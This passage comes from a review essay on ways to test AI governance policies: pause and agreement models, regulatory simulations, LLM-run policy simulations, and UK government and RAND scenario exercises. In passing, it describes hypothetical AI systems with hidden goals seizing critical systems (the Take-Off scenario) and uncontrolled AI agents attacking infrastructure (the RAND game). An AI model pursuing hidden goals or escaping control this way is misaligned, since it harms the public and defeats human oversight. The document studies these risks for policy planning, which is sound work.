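These results depend heavily on the 40 percent figure. If the same pause lowered the chance of catastrophe only to 60 percent, Gan's method would set the productivity of safety research less than half as high, and no rule could satisfy both promises at that ceiling.

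### Six rules in ten versions of the model

Gan comes closest to exploratory modelling when testing six rules in ten versions of the safety technology. One version is the baseline, and three change how productive safety research is. In another, safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, in another it becomes more productive with more computing power, and in another half of what researchers learn stops being useful by the end of the period. In one, some safety research also advances capability, and in the last two the danger continues after the period ends. The table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off the 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The last column, calculated from Gan's results, shows each rule's largest regret across the ten versions.

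| Rule | Baseline | Worst version | Best version | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 58.6 | 15.3 | 70.9 | 5.5 |
| 12-month pause, with freed computing power going to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 67.8 | 9.9 |
| Minimum share for safety research, taken from customers | 29.1 | 7.4 | 43.7 | 31.4 |
| 12-month pause, with all computing power going to customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 16.7 | 57.1 |
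| Ceiling on monthly risk | 10.5 | −24.5 | 73.7 | 82.5 |
| Only older models allowed in AI research | 6.8 | −12.1 | 36.0 | 51.8 |

Of these six policies, minimum shares have the smallest maximum regret, and the pause with safety research has the best worst case. Either would be a reasonable choice, but neither is safe in any ordinary sense. Minimum shares still leave a 16 percent chance of catastrophe in the baseline, and a 60 percent chance when safety research is a quarter as productive.

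The risk ceiling raises the chance of catastrophe in four of the ten versions. A laboratory that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling may spend so many extra months near it that the total risk goes up. In the baseline, complying this way leaves a 64.5 percent chance of catastrophe, but a year of safety research followed by the original development path satisfies the same ceiling and leaves a 2 percent chance. A law that sets only the ceiling could therefore lead to either result.

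The AI Futures Project considers a risk limit the best regime if the government can carry it out well. It argues that minimum shares add most of their extra time early on, though time is more valuable later, when more capable AI could help with safety research. The ten versions give this some support, because the risk limit ranks first in the two where safety research becomes more productive as either AI capability or computing power grows. In the baseline, productivity stays constant. Evidence on whether better models speed up safety research could therefore settle much of the disagreement between Gan's baseline and the AI Futures Project, whose numbers it uses.

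The comparison also gives every rule an unrealistic advantage, because Gan adjusts the rule's settings separately for each version, whereas a regulator would have to choose them before knowing which version was true. In another test, Gan keeps the settings fixed while the productivity of safety research varies. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, minimum shares still lower the chance of catastrophe by 15 percentage points, and the pause with safety research lowers it by about 20. The ceiling raises it by 20 points and delays development by 52 months. The adjustments therefore don't seem to explain why minimum shares and the pause with safety research perform best. If safety research is almost useless, though, minimum shares make matters slightly worse, because they lengthen the time that dangerous models are in use.

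### When to pause

A pause gives researchers time to make later models safer, but the current model remains dangerous while they work. For a short pause, the total risk saved per month is

m × A − w

where *m* is the monthly growth in safety knowledge, *A* is the risk still ahead and *w* is the monthly risk of standing still. At the start of the baseline, with the usual share of computing power for safety, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It turns negative after month 15.9, when the current model is already dangerous and little of the period remains to be made safer.

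Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause that moves capability researchers' computing power to safety.

| Productivity of safety research | Knowledge still useful at the end | Best start | Points saved if the pause starts at once | Points saved at best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | Month 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Triples | All | Month 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Constant | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
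| Triples | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

The best date to start the pause varies by nine months, but starting at once is at most 3.1 points worse than starting on the best date. When Gan doubles the length of the full-speed period to 36 months, the best start in the last row moves to month 26, and starting at once is 6.2 points worse. An early pause is therefore a fairly robust choice here, provided that officials notice when the period has begun and that at least half of the early research remains useful. Gan doesn't test what happens if almost none of the early research remains useful.

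### How growing computing power weakens an agreement

A country that pauses alone will eventually lose its lead, so a longer pause requires an agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses the same model of AI development to study one between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas. If its own research runs at a constant speed *a*, and it closes a share δ of the capability gap *G* each month by copying, it catches up with a leader that has stopped after

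(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months

In the calibrated model, copying initially provides 81 percent of the follower's progress but slows as the gap closes, so a six-month lead can take 12 months to close.

If both countries pause but their stocks of chips keep growing, a follower that secretly breaks the agreement has more computing power the later it starts. It needs 12 months to catch up if it starts at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 months after two years. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover the breach and respond, even though the visible gap hasn't changed.

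Gan then asks whether inspections could still hold the agreement together. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it breaks out undetected. If inspectors discover a breakout in time, the other country resumes development and both end up with 1.0. Let *m* be the average number of findings per month that inspections would produce during a breach, and *w* the number of months available to respond. The chance of getting away with it is e^(−mw), so cheating doesn't pay if

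3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. Inspections cost each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so *m* can't exceed 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.056. The response time must therefore be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this in month 18.9, after which the inspections needed to deter cheating cost more than the agreement is worth.

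| Change to the baseline | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never holds |
| Responding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |
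| Full-speed development takes 36 months | 19.1 |

The date varies far too much to use as a forecast. The response time shrinks under all these changes, but this follows almost directly from the assumption that computing power grows throughout the pause. If a treaty also froze each side's computing power, the catch-up time in this model would stop falling. The result is therefore a strong reason to include chips in an agreement, but much weaker evidence about how long such an agreement would last.

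Deterrence also gives only limited protection, because at the minimum level of inspections, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. As in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, racing remains stable even when an agreement is possible, so the model shows that cooperation could last once it began, but not that countries would start cooperating.

Gan wrote the test with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* in mind. This scenario, offered as a recommendation and not a prediction, describes a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. By Gan's account, the plan includes a pause from 2035 to 2040, far longer than 18.9 months. But that pause would begin when AI matches top human experts, while the model's pause begins much earlier, when AI automates coding, so the calculation doesn't show that the plan would fail.

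### What happens after someone finishes first

The baseline in Gan's second paper assumes that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country completes the period safely, perhaps because that country can then protect the world from the other's AI. The alternative is that each country remains dangerous until it finishes its own development. The choice between these assumptions matters more than any of the numbers in the last table.

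| Policy | Catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Catastrophe if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Leader sets minimum shares, with 5% for capability research | 41% | 86% |
| Leader sets a ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

A unilateral pause does 12 points better than minimum shares under the first assumption and 8 points worse under the second. This is structural uncertainty, and it shifts the result for a joint pause between 7 and 79 percent, a larger difference than most of those between policies.

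### Why agreement between these models is weak evidence

Both of Gan's papers find that minimum shares for safety research work better than a ceiling on monthly risk, at least when laboratories comply with the ceiling by slowing down just enough. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two independent studies, because the papers have the same author and use the same equations for AI development and the same worked example. An error in the equations or the example would affect both.

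A second estimate adds little in that situation. If two estimates have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + ρ)/2 times the variance of either one. Averaging therefore halves the variance when the errors are independent, but cuts it by only 5 percent when their correlation is 0.9. Nobody knows how correlated the errors of Gan's two models are, but the correlation must be high for any estimate that depends on how dangerous AI is or how well safety research works.

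The 18.9-month limit doesn't depend on the worked example's risk figures of 75 and 40 percent. It depends on the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up, and on payoffs Gan chose, which separately assume a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. When Gan uses the calibrated model's risks instead, with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe from a race, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower win than resume development, so its threat to respond isn't credible.

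Lower estimates of the danger don't necessarily help either. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, and a forecasting group's estimate of 25 percent. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk, the agreement is worth so little to the two countries that it can hold only for the first 0.1 months. In the first paper, lowering the risk to 25, 10 or 5 percent leaves the 57 and 69 percent productivity thresholds unchanged. That is because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk and assumes that a pause still removes the same share of the risk, so the result doesn't show that the thresholds are robust.

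The agreement between Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's is more informative. The two models use different equations, and Fudenberg and Koh don't use the worked example, yet in both, restraint becomes harder to sustain when a rival can get further ahead before anyone notices. But both models assume that the players calculate their interests correctly and know the size of the danger, so they could be wrong for the same reason.

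### What a full RDM study would need

These models could support a full RDM study. Gan's models run in a web browser, so simulating thousands of futures should be feasible. The analyst would first have to fix each policy's settings. The policies tested should also include combinations, such as minimum shares at home with an inspected pause abroad, and rules that change as evidence about safety research comes in.

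The uncertainties would have to vary together. Gan mostly changes one assumption at a time, which can miss how they interact. For example, tripling the productivity of safety research doesn't change the best start date for a pause, and letting half the knowledge fade moves it by only two months, but doing both moves it by nine months. A sample that varied productivity, lost knowledge, computing power, copying and the cost of inspections together might reveal other such interactions.

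The study would also need rival models. The danger could end when the first country finishes in one set of runs and continue in another. Some models should let laboratories choose their own speed, as Fudenberg and Koh do, because Gan's laboratories always obey the rules. But if laboratories can choose, and both racing and pacing are stable, one policy in one future has two possible results and the model doesn't determine which will happen. Water planners seldom face this difficulty. The analyst would have to treat the laboratories' expectations of each other as a further uncertainty and run both cases.

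For scenario discovery, an analyst might define failure as a chance of catastrophe above 10 percent, or a delay of more than a year. Minimum shares fail the catastrophe test in eight of Gan's ten versions, but each version changes only one feature, and ten are too few to show which combinations of features lead to failure. With several thousand versions, the analyst might find that minimum shares fail mainly when safety research is unproductive and its results don't carry over to stronger models. Researchers could then try to measure how productive the research is and how well its results carry over before a government had to choose a policy.

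## Simulations of people and institutions, including those run by language models

In Gan's model, laboratories always obey the rules, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, companies always calculate their interests correctly. An agent-based model can drop both assumptions, because each actor has its own rules of behaviour. A simulated AI company might decide each month how much testing to do based on its costs, its rivals and the last fine anyone paid. Users then choose among the products. Companies that test less have more accidents, and a regulator who hears about only some of these accidents decides whether to inspect more. Each actor responds the next month to what the others did.

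In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that governments should test AI rules this way before adopting them, because companies will redesign or relabel their products to escape the stricter risk categories. A companion paper, *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, draws on Paz's experience of simulating why engineering students drop out. Universities have years of records on how students respond to rules, but Paz accepts that AI regulation is too new to have comparable records.

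Reddel's two sketches are also proposals without results. In the fairness sketch, regulators tighten or loosen their policies, and the analyst looks at how groups of users fare under different definitions of fairness. The existential-risk sketch compares a world where superintelligence arrives quickly and without safeguards to one where countries cooperate on strict rules. To run either, someone would have to write down how a laboratory or ministry behaves. A few recent studies have done this for simpler questions.

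### Firms that learn where the line is

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) simulates what happens when a regulator replaces a vague rule with a precise, machine-readable one. The model is about regulation in general, but AI laws that apply only above a certain amount of computing power use the same kind of precise rule.

Each simulated market has 80 firms and runs for 240 periods. A firm chooses among seven strategies, from doing far more than the law requires to openly breaking it. One barely legal strategy costs a fifth as much as the most careful one and does more than five times as much harm. Firms learn by trial and error which strategies are profitable after fines and reputational damage, and they copy profitable rivals. Consumers respond to price, quality, reputation and perceived risk.

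The table shows averages over 30 runs for each type of rule. A firm is "just inside the line" if its conduct is legal but within 0.045 of the limit, which starts at 0.58 on the model's risk scale. Churn measures how much the rule keeps changing.

| Rule | Firms just inside the line | Harm to consumers | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 36.7% | 0.175 | 0 |
| Precise and fixed | 41.1% | 0.202 | 0 |
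| Precise, with routine updates | 40.9% | 0.194 | 0.24 |
| Precise, set by a regulator that learns by trial and error | 38.2% | 0.183 | 3.11 |
| Precise, with updates, random audits and a check on actual harm | 38.0% | 0.177 | 0.20 |

Routine updates reduce harm a little but barely change how many firms operate close to the limit, because firms find the new limit. The last rule does better with the same expected number of audits. Nearly all of its advantage in reducing harm comes from the check on actual harm. In a smaller set of runs, removing that check raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random element raised it only to 0.179. This result is less encouraging for AI, because a regulator can check for harm only once some harm is visible, and the worst dangers of advanced AI may come without that warning.

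Vague rules also look safest in the table, mainly because the modeller assumed that precise rules have harmful side effects. The table therefore doesn't show that vague rules are safest, and Xufeng He doesn't conclude that they are. In this model, a precise rule sharpens the regulator's measurements, but it also makes firms adjust faster, copy each other more and do more harm through loopholes. Harm was 0.201 with all these effects and 0.179 when precision only sharpened the measurements, so the assumed side effects account for most of the extra harm. An earlier version of the model had a worse problem, because less noise in the measurements could make firms appear to crowd the line even when their behaviour had hardly changed. Xufeng He rebuilt the model to separate changes in measurement from changes in behaviour.

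Xufeng He also used Latin hypercube sampling to draw 96 combinations of seven assumptions, and ran each combination three times. The precision of the rule remained the strongest influence on crowding. An analyst could search a larger sample for the conditions in which the check on harm stops working.

Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond Private or Public*, show what can go wrong without such a search. Their model of the market for language models has competing companies, 2,000 users and a government. They ran it 100 times under each of five policies: no intervention, subsidies for open models, a tax on harmful side effects, a cap on market share, and a combined package. The combined package had the highest welfare score, 45,275, which was 13.2 percent above no intervention. The 95 percent confidence interval was narrow, from 45,235 to 45,316.

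That interval measures the random variation between runs that share the same assumptions. Using 10,000 runs would make it about ten times narrower but add no knowledge of the real market. Zhang and Zhang checked that the ranking of policies holds when they change the number of users and runs, but the doubts are about the model's other assumptions. The package also has a built-in advantage, because their theory contains several market failures and the package has an instrument for each.

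### Evolutionary games

Many studies of AI regulation use a simpler relative of the agent-based model called an evolutionary game. It tracks only the share of each population that uses each strategy, and strategies that pay better spread. If *x* is the share of companies that comply with a rule, the standard equation is

rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × (payoff from complying − payoff from cutting corners)

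Suppose cutting corners saves a company 2 and the fine is 5, but only a share *y* of regulators enforce the rule. Complying is the better choice when the expected fine, 5*y*, is above 2, so *y* must exceed 40 percent. Suppose enforcing costs a regulator 1 and brings a benefit of 3 × (1 − *x*), where *x* is the share of companies that comply, because there is more to catch when fewer companies comply. Enforcing is then worthwhile only while *x* is below two thirds. Once compliance passes that level, fewer regulators enforce the rule, more companies cut corners, and enforcement rises again. With these numbers, the two shares cycle indefinitely.

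With more parties, the same equations can settle into very different outcomes. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) models AI companies, users and government regulators. Under some parameters, companies don't produce accurate information, users accept it anyway and regulators do nothing. Under others, regulators keep enforcing the rules, yet companies still produce inaccurate information and users still accept it. *Trust or Check?* (2026) separates trust from the decision to use a product, two things earlier models had merged. It finds that companies can shift more and more risk onto their users unless other conditions counteract this. These results are useful as warnings about what could happen, but judging which outcome is likely would require measuring the payoffs.

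The result can also depend on whether the players are represented by equations or by language models. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) cites an earlier finding from such equations that regulation was effective and development safe only if users made their trust in developers depend on how effective the regulators were. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) gave the same three roles to language models and found nearly the opposite. When users' trust was conditional, developers and regulators tended to behave worse, and users ended up not trusting them. Full trust made good behaviour more likely. The two methods would therefore support opposite choices for a government deciding whether to campaign for more trust in AI or to encourage people to be more demanding.

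### Companies played by language models

A language model can play a company's strategy team in a simulation without anyone writing its decision rules. It receives a description of the month's accidents and rivals' moves, and produces a budget allocation. The simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) can run with either language models or written rules in these roles, so users can compare the two and see what the language models add.

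The simulation has six AI developers, a regulator, four kinds of funder, news media, 51 groups of consumers and an evaluator who publishes test scores. It runs for 40 monthly rounds to examine whether keeping tests secret makes the scores a better guide to how satisfied users will be. When language models made the decisions, secrecy narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on 10 of 13 tests and widened it on the other three. When written rules made the decisions instead, secrecy changed the gap in the same direction as before on 12 of the 13 tests.

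One of the three exceptions is a test of clinical reasoning, which mostly measures medical knowledge. Dave and colleagues assume that a secret test weights skills somewhat differently from its public version. In this case, the secret version gives less weight to medical knowledge and more to general reasoning, where the developers are stronger, so their scores rise even though they serve doctors no better.

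In the version with written rules, this assumption about weights accounts for at least 93 percent of the change in the gap, even if developers' capabilities stay the same. Both versions also use the same scoring system, so their agreement can't confirm that part of the model. The simulated history was still necessary, because applying the new weights to the developers' starting capabilities gives the wrong direction for three tests.

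For this question, the language models added little except cost. They may matter more for other questions. In one small comparison of policies on evaluators' conflicts of interest, the effect on market concentration had opposite signs with and without language models. Running both versions is a cheap way to find out when a result depends on how the actors make decisions.

### Searching two billion combinations of policies

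*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write and judge stories about the future. It covers three harms from generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had already proposed measures against each, such as requiring publishers to disclose any use of AI in news stories. The 31 measures against political manipulation can be combined in 2³¹, or just over two billion, ways.

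The method starts with three short stories about each harm, set in the United States about five years ahead. A language model rewrites them as if a given combination of measures were in force. A second model then rates the old and new versions from 1 to 5 for severity and for magnitude, meaning how many people the harm affects. The combination's score is

F = α × M − β × C + γ × D

*M* is the harm reduction, which is 0.65 times the fall in severity plus 0.35 times the fall in magnitude, averaged over the three stories. *C* is the total cost of the measures, each of which the researchers rated from 1 to 3. *D* is the average public support for the measures, calculated as priority times agreement from a survey. The researchers put the components on a common scale and choose the weights α, β and γ. A genetic algorithm searches for combinations with high scores. It needs these weights at the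 start, unlike the searches that keep several objectives separate.

The table gives the average results across the three harms.

| Weights (harm, cost, public support) | Measures chosen | Fall in severity | Fall in magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 2 | 1.19 | 0.94 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 2 | 1.42 | 1.24 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.49 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
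| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 7 | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 11 | 1.76 | 1.60 |

The weights affect how many measures the search recommends. When cost had no weight, two thirds of the runs included at least one measure that the researchers considered legally or technically impossible, such as a ban on using AI to misrepresent facts. Removing the impossible measures first also makes the problem much smaller, leaving 22 measures against political manipulation, or about four million combinations.

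The weights have much less effect on the harm reduction. A single measure achieves 73 percent of the fall in severity that eleven measures achieve. For political manipulation, with equal weights, that measure is a requirement that technology companies be open about how they collect and use data. This requirement alone seems unlikely to prevent most of the harm that a large package could. The result probably arises because a language model told to rewrite a story with a policy in force tends to write one in which the policy works. Analysts could test this by including a measure that is clearly unrelated to the harm.

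Barnett and colleagues stress that their method measures perceived rather than actual harm reduction, since the ratings show how bad a story seems to readers. The simulated companies look for loopholes, as firms do in Xufeng He's model, only if the language model happens to write that into the story. The researchers therefore offer the results as a starting point for deliberation and for more expensive evaluation.

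The model's ratings measure perception reasonably well. On 18 stories rated by 109 people, they correlated with human ratings at 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for magnitude. With so few stories, and each counted as one observation, the severity result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. In an earlier and larger set of stories, individual raters hardly agreed, so the average that the model matches describes few of the raters.

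The language models cost much less than human readers would have. The first generation of the search for political manipulation tests about 200 combinations on three stories each. Six human readers per story, at the 50 cents per rating that the researchers paid, would have cost about $1,800 for that generation alone. A complete run with language models cost $60 to $180.

### Simulated experts and draft models

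Language models can also help before a simulation runs, by supplying expert judgements or writing the simulation model. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026), one language model played five experts discussing Germany's energy transition up to 2050. The panel agreed on 15 factors with three possible states each, then scored how strongly each state of one factor supports or hinders each state of every other factor, on a scale from −3 to +3. That takes 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 scores, which would exhaust most human panels.

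A program then looks for futures in which the factors fit together. For each factor, it adds up the influence of all the others on each possible state. A future is consistent if every factor is in the state with the most support. The program also varies the scores at random, with larger changes where the panel was less confident, to see which futures remain consistent. A second simulated panel, made up of stakeholders, chooses a preferred path.

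Ross and Ross told the experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, and they kept more than 250,000 words of transcript so that anyone can trace a decision. But all five experts draw on one model and share its knowledge and gaps, so their agreement is weak evidence, for the same reason that agreement between Gan's two papers is. The confidence ratings also come from that model. If it gives a factor the wrong score with high confidence, the program will vary that score too little, and a future may look robust when it isn't. Ross and Ross present the work as a proof of concept and suggest that human experts could step in at any stage.

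Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) tried a more modest use, turning a plain-language description of a problem into a working model. In four steps, a language model identifies the uncertainties, objectives and possible actions, suggests other perspectives on the problem, combines them and writes a Python program that runs in the EMA Workbench. People check and correct each step. The researchers tested this on a town that pollutes a lake and on a wind-power company bidding in an electricity market. Both programs were acceptable after a few rounds of correction. The electricity market is the better test because the lake problem is a standard exercise with public code, which the language model may have seen in training.

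Code is also the easiest part of a simulation to check, but a program that runs correctly can still rest on a wrong assumption about how AI developers behave. The greatest benefit for AI policy may be that rival models become easy to build, so an analyst could add one in which AI developers lobby to repeal a cap.

### How far to trust simulated people

Convincing dialogue is poor evidence that a simulation is accurate, but researchers often rely on it. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 35 studies with language-model agents, 15 of which had no validation beyond someone's judgement that the results were plausible. The paper instead compares simulations with records of real AI policies, using only evidence from before each decision where possible.

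In one test, language models had to predict which of 34 kinds of stakeholder a policy would affect and whether each would gain or lose. For all three models tested, a single prompt covering all the stakeholders gave more accurate predictions than a separate agent for each one. Letting the agents talk for up to 20 rounds did not consistently improve the results. In another test, a language model read the text of bills and predicted whether each would pass. Its accuracy was 80 percent, giving passed and failed bills equal weight, compared with 86 percent for a simple rule based only on whether a bill was a US federal bill. Adding information about earlier events raised the model's accuracy to 89 percent.

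All three language models are far behind those of late 2026, which may well predict better. Better models may still be sensitive to prompts, because developers train them to follow instructions. When Le and colleagues simulated the 2022 US export controls on semiconductors, none of the 77 coalitions that the agents formed included both American and Chinese actors. After the researchers told the agents to include a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 coalitions did. What looked like persuasion was also partly an effect of mentioning the action. Agents took an action 6 percent of the time when nobody had proposed it, 36 percent after hearing another agent's full argument for it, and 41 percent when the prompt merely listed it as an option.

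Barnett and colleagues note that language models are better at reproducing averages and norms than the behaviour of particular groups, especially marginalised ones, whom they tend to caricature. The models' answers also vary less than people's. They are therefore better suited to a study of average ratings, like Barnett's, than to a search for the conditions in which a policy fails. Suppose each of six AI companies has an independent 5 percent chance of secretly evading a rule. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. If a language model always plays the typical company, which complies, the simulation will show no evasion, and the policy will look more robust than it is, however many times the simulation is run.

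### Exploring a simulation instead of consulting it

Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, thinks part of the problem is how people use these simulations. Older agent-based models came with sliders and batch runs. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, a user can vary how much people prefer neighbours like themselves and find that even a mild preference produces strongly segregated neighbourhoods. A simulation built from language models works more like a chatbot. An official describes a policy, reads what happens, judges whether the story is believable, and then perhaps tries another policy. Chen argues that this encourages people to treat the simulation as a crystal ball, and that greater accuracy alone won't earn their trust, because nobody knows the right answer to a policy question in advance.

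Chen proposes that designers build tools for comparing many runs, where differences between runs are treated as information and not as a sign that the system is unreliable. This applies Bankes's distinction between predicting and exploring to the interface. However, Chen doesn't test the idea on officials and admits that exploring can also produce false confidence. Accuracy also matters more for exploration than Chen's argument suggests, because comparing runs can't reveal evasion if no company evades in any of them.

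Analysts can still use the idea if they treat prompt wording and the choice of language model as further uncertainties and sample them like any others. In the export-control example, they would report that coalitions across the two blocs appear only when the prompt includes a request for them, which is more informative than either count alone. A finding that held across many wordings, several language models and a version with written rules would be worth testing on people.

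## Written scenarios and exercises with human players

Officials can test a policy without a computer model by judging how it would fare in each of a few written accounts of the future, or by playing the decision-makers in an invented crisis.

The best argument for using human players is that nobody knows the relationships a model would need. An ensemble varies the numbers inside relationships that someone has already written down, and there is no tested account of what a president would do in the week after AI agents attacked the power grid. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, argue that games are useful when the relationships within a policy problem are unknown or nobody yet understands which factors matter. Players bring motives, departmental loyalties and misunderstandings that a modeller would have to think of in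 advance. Smith and colleagues also expect the US government to make much of its policy on advanced AI in response to crises, so officials' behaviour under pressure is part of the problem.

Officials are also more likely to use a written scenario, because a policy team can discuss it in an afternoon without learning any software. The UK's chief scientific adviser says that departments across the government have used an earlier set of AI scenarios to test their policies.

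### How the UK government built its five scenarios

The Government Office for Science wrote that earlier set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five factors that were both important and very uncertain, and described two plausible extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They then checked whether each pair of extremes could plausibly occur together and removed the combinations that contained a conflict. That left 13, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

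The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, replaced them. It uses six factors: the capability of the best systems, access to them, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. The Office used to treat labour displacement as part of adoption, but separated the two because AI could be widely used without displacing many workers. It rewrote all the scenarios and added a new one, Augmented Growth, to better balance risks and opportunities.

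| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Jobs | Security and international relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Losses limited to certain roles and sectors | Defences contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Same as Slow Burn | Considerable losses | Cheap open models help criminals as well as businesses |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Some losses, many new roles | Allies agree on safety standards |
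| Transformation Economy | Same as Augmented Growth | Large losses in cognitive work | AI is mostly safe, but profits go overseas |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Widespread losses | AI systems with hidden goals gain control of critical systems during an arms race |

The scenarios contain no new action by the UK government, so a department can add its own policy to each and consider what would happen. The Office suggests that teams ask, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?" They can then write more detailed versions of the scenarios for their own field, look for those in which the policy misses its aim, and adapt the policy. The Office doesn't say how likely each scenario is, so a team whose policy fails only in Take-Off has to decide for itself how much that matters.

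The Office hopes that every department will use the set as a common baseline. This would make their plans easier to compare, but a future missing from the set could then be missing from every department's plans. Drescher saw the same danger in think tanks sharing one computer model.

### What five scenarios can't separate

Suppose a department wants to pay for retraining by taxing the profits of AI companies, and concludes that the plan would fail in Transformation Economy and Take-Off but work in the other three scenarios. The plan might fail because too many people would need retraining, or because it would raise too little money, since a few foreign companies control the best systems in both scenarios. The two problems need different fixes, but the department can't tell from the scenarios which one causes the failure because they always occur together.

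An ensemble can vary the two causes separately. Five scenarios can't separate the effects of six factors, even in the simplest case, where each factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount from a policy's success, because there are seven unknown numbers (one for each factor and one for the starting level) and only five results to determine them. The department could separate the two causes here by writing a sixth scenario with heavy job losses and profits that stay in the UK.

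The five scenarios leave out some plausible futures. None combines very capable AI with little use of it. The Office generally assumes that more capable AI will lead to wider adoption, but accepts that the public, the law or a shortage of computing power could hold adoption back. Six factors with two extremes each give 64 combinations, so any set of five scenarios leaves out nearly all of them.

The omissions matter less if the scenario writers choose well. A policy that fails in 19 percent of futures has about a 35 percent chance of passing in all five futures chosen at random (0.81⁵). Experts who aim for variety should catch the failure more often. However, *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) points out that workshops are open to participants' biases. It describes the evidence that scenario planning counters tunnel vision as mixed.

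The written scenarios include things that the economic models leave out. In Slow Burn, populist parties campaign against AI, and public opposition deters some organisations from using it in hospitals, schools and criminal justice. Sytsma assumed no serious political backlash when simulating a world of AI agents. An analyst who had read Slow Burn first might have included a backlash in the simulation.

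### Playing through a crisis

Unlike readers of a written scenario, participants in a game make the decisions themselves. Intelligence Rising, one of the longer-running games about AI, began in September 2020. An independent party systematically questioned its three lead facilitators about what they had learned in the almost four years to July 2024. They concluded, among other things, that AI poses many kinds of risk to society, including immediate ones such as disinformation. That may well be true, but a facilitator could have believed it before the first game, so it's hard to know how much the games contributed to this conclusion.

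RAND keeps a fuller record in its Infinite Potential exercises, where a dedicated notetaker follows each discussion and analysts compare the notes from several groups. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the first report in the series, covers a scenario in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within a year, and an American company says that it has already succeeded and wants the US government's help. Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, writes that even experienced policymakers struggled with the combination of technical and geopolitical uncertainty. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no such confusion, since both companies in it know how large the danger is.

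The robot insurgency shows how an exercise works. Ten to sixteen people play members of the committee that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The session lasts two hours and requires no preparation. In the first turn, a cyberattack has taken over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the country. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are seizing factories. The agents don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

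RAND ran this exercise four times in 2025, with different players each time. The response players wanted depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If they suspected China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they would have liked to include China in a broad coalition. If they suspected a rogue AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time.

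The players also looked for measures that would be right whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" options. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures suit several futures, which gives some support to relying on a few good scenarios. But the players found no such option for how to treat China.

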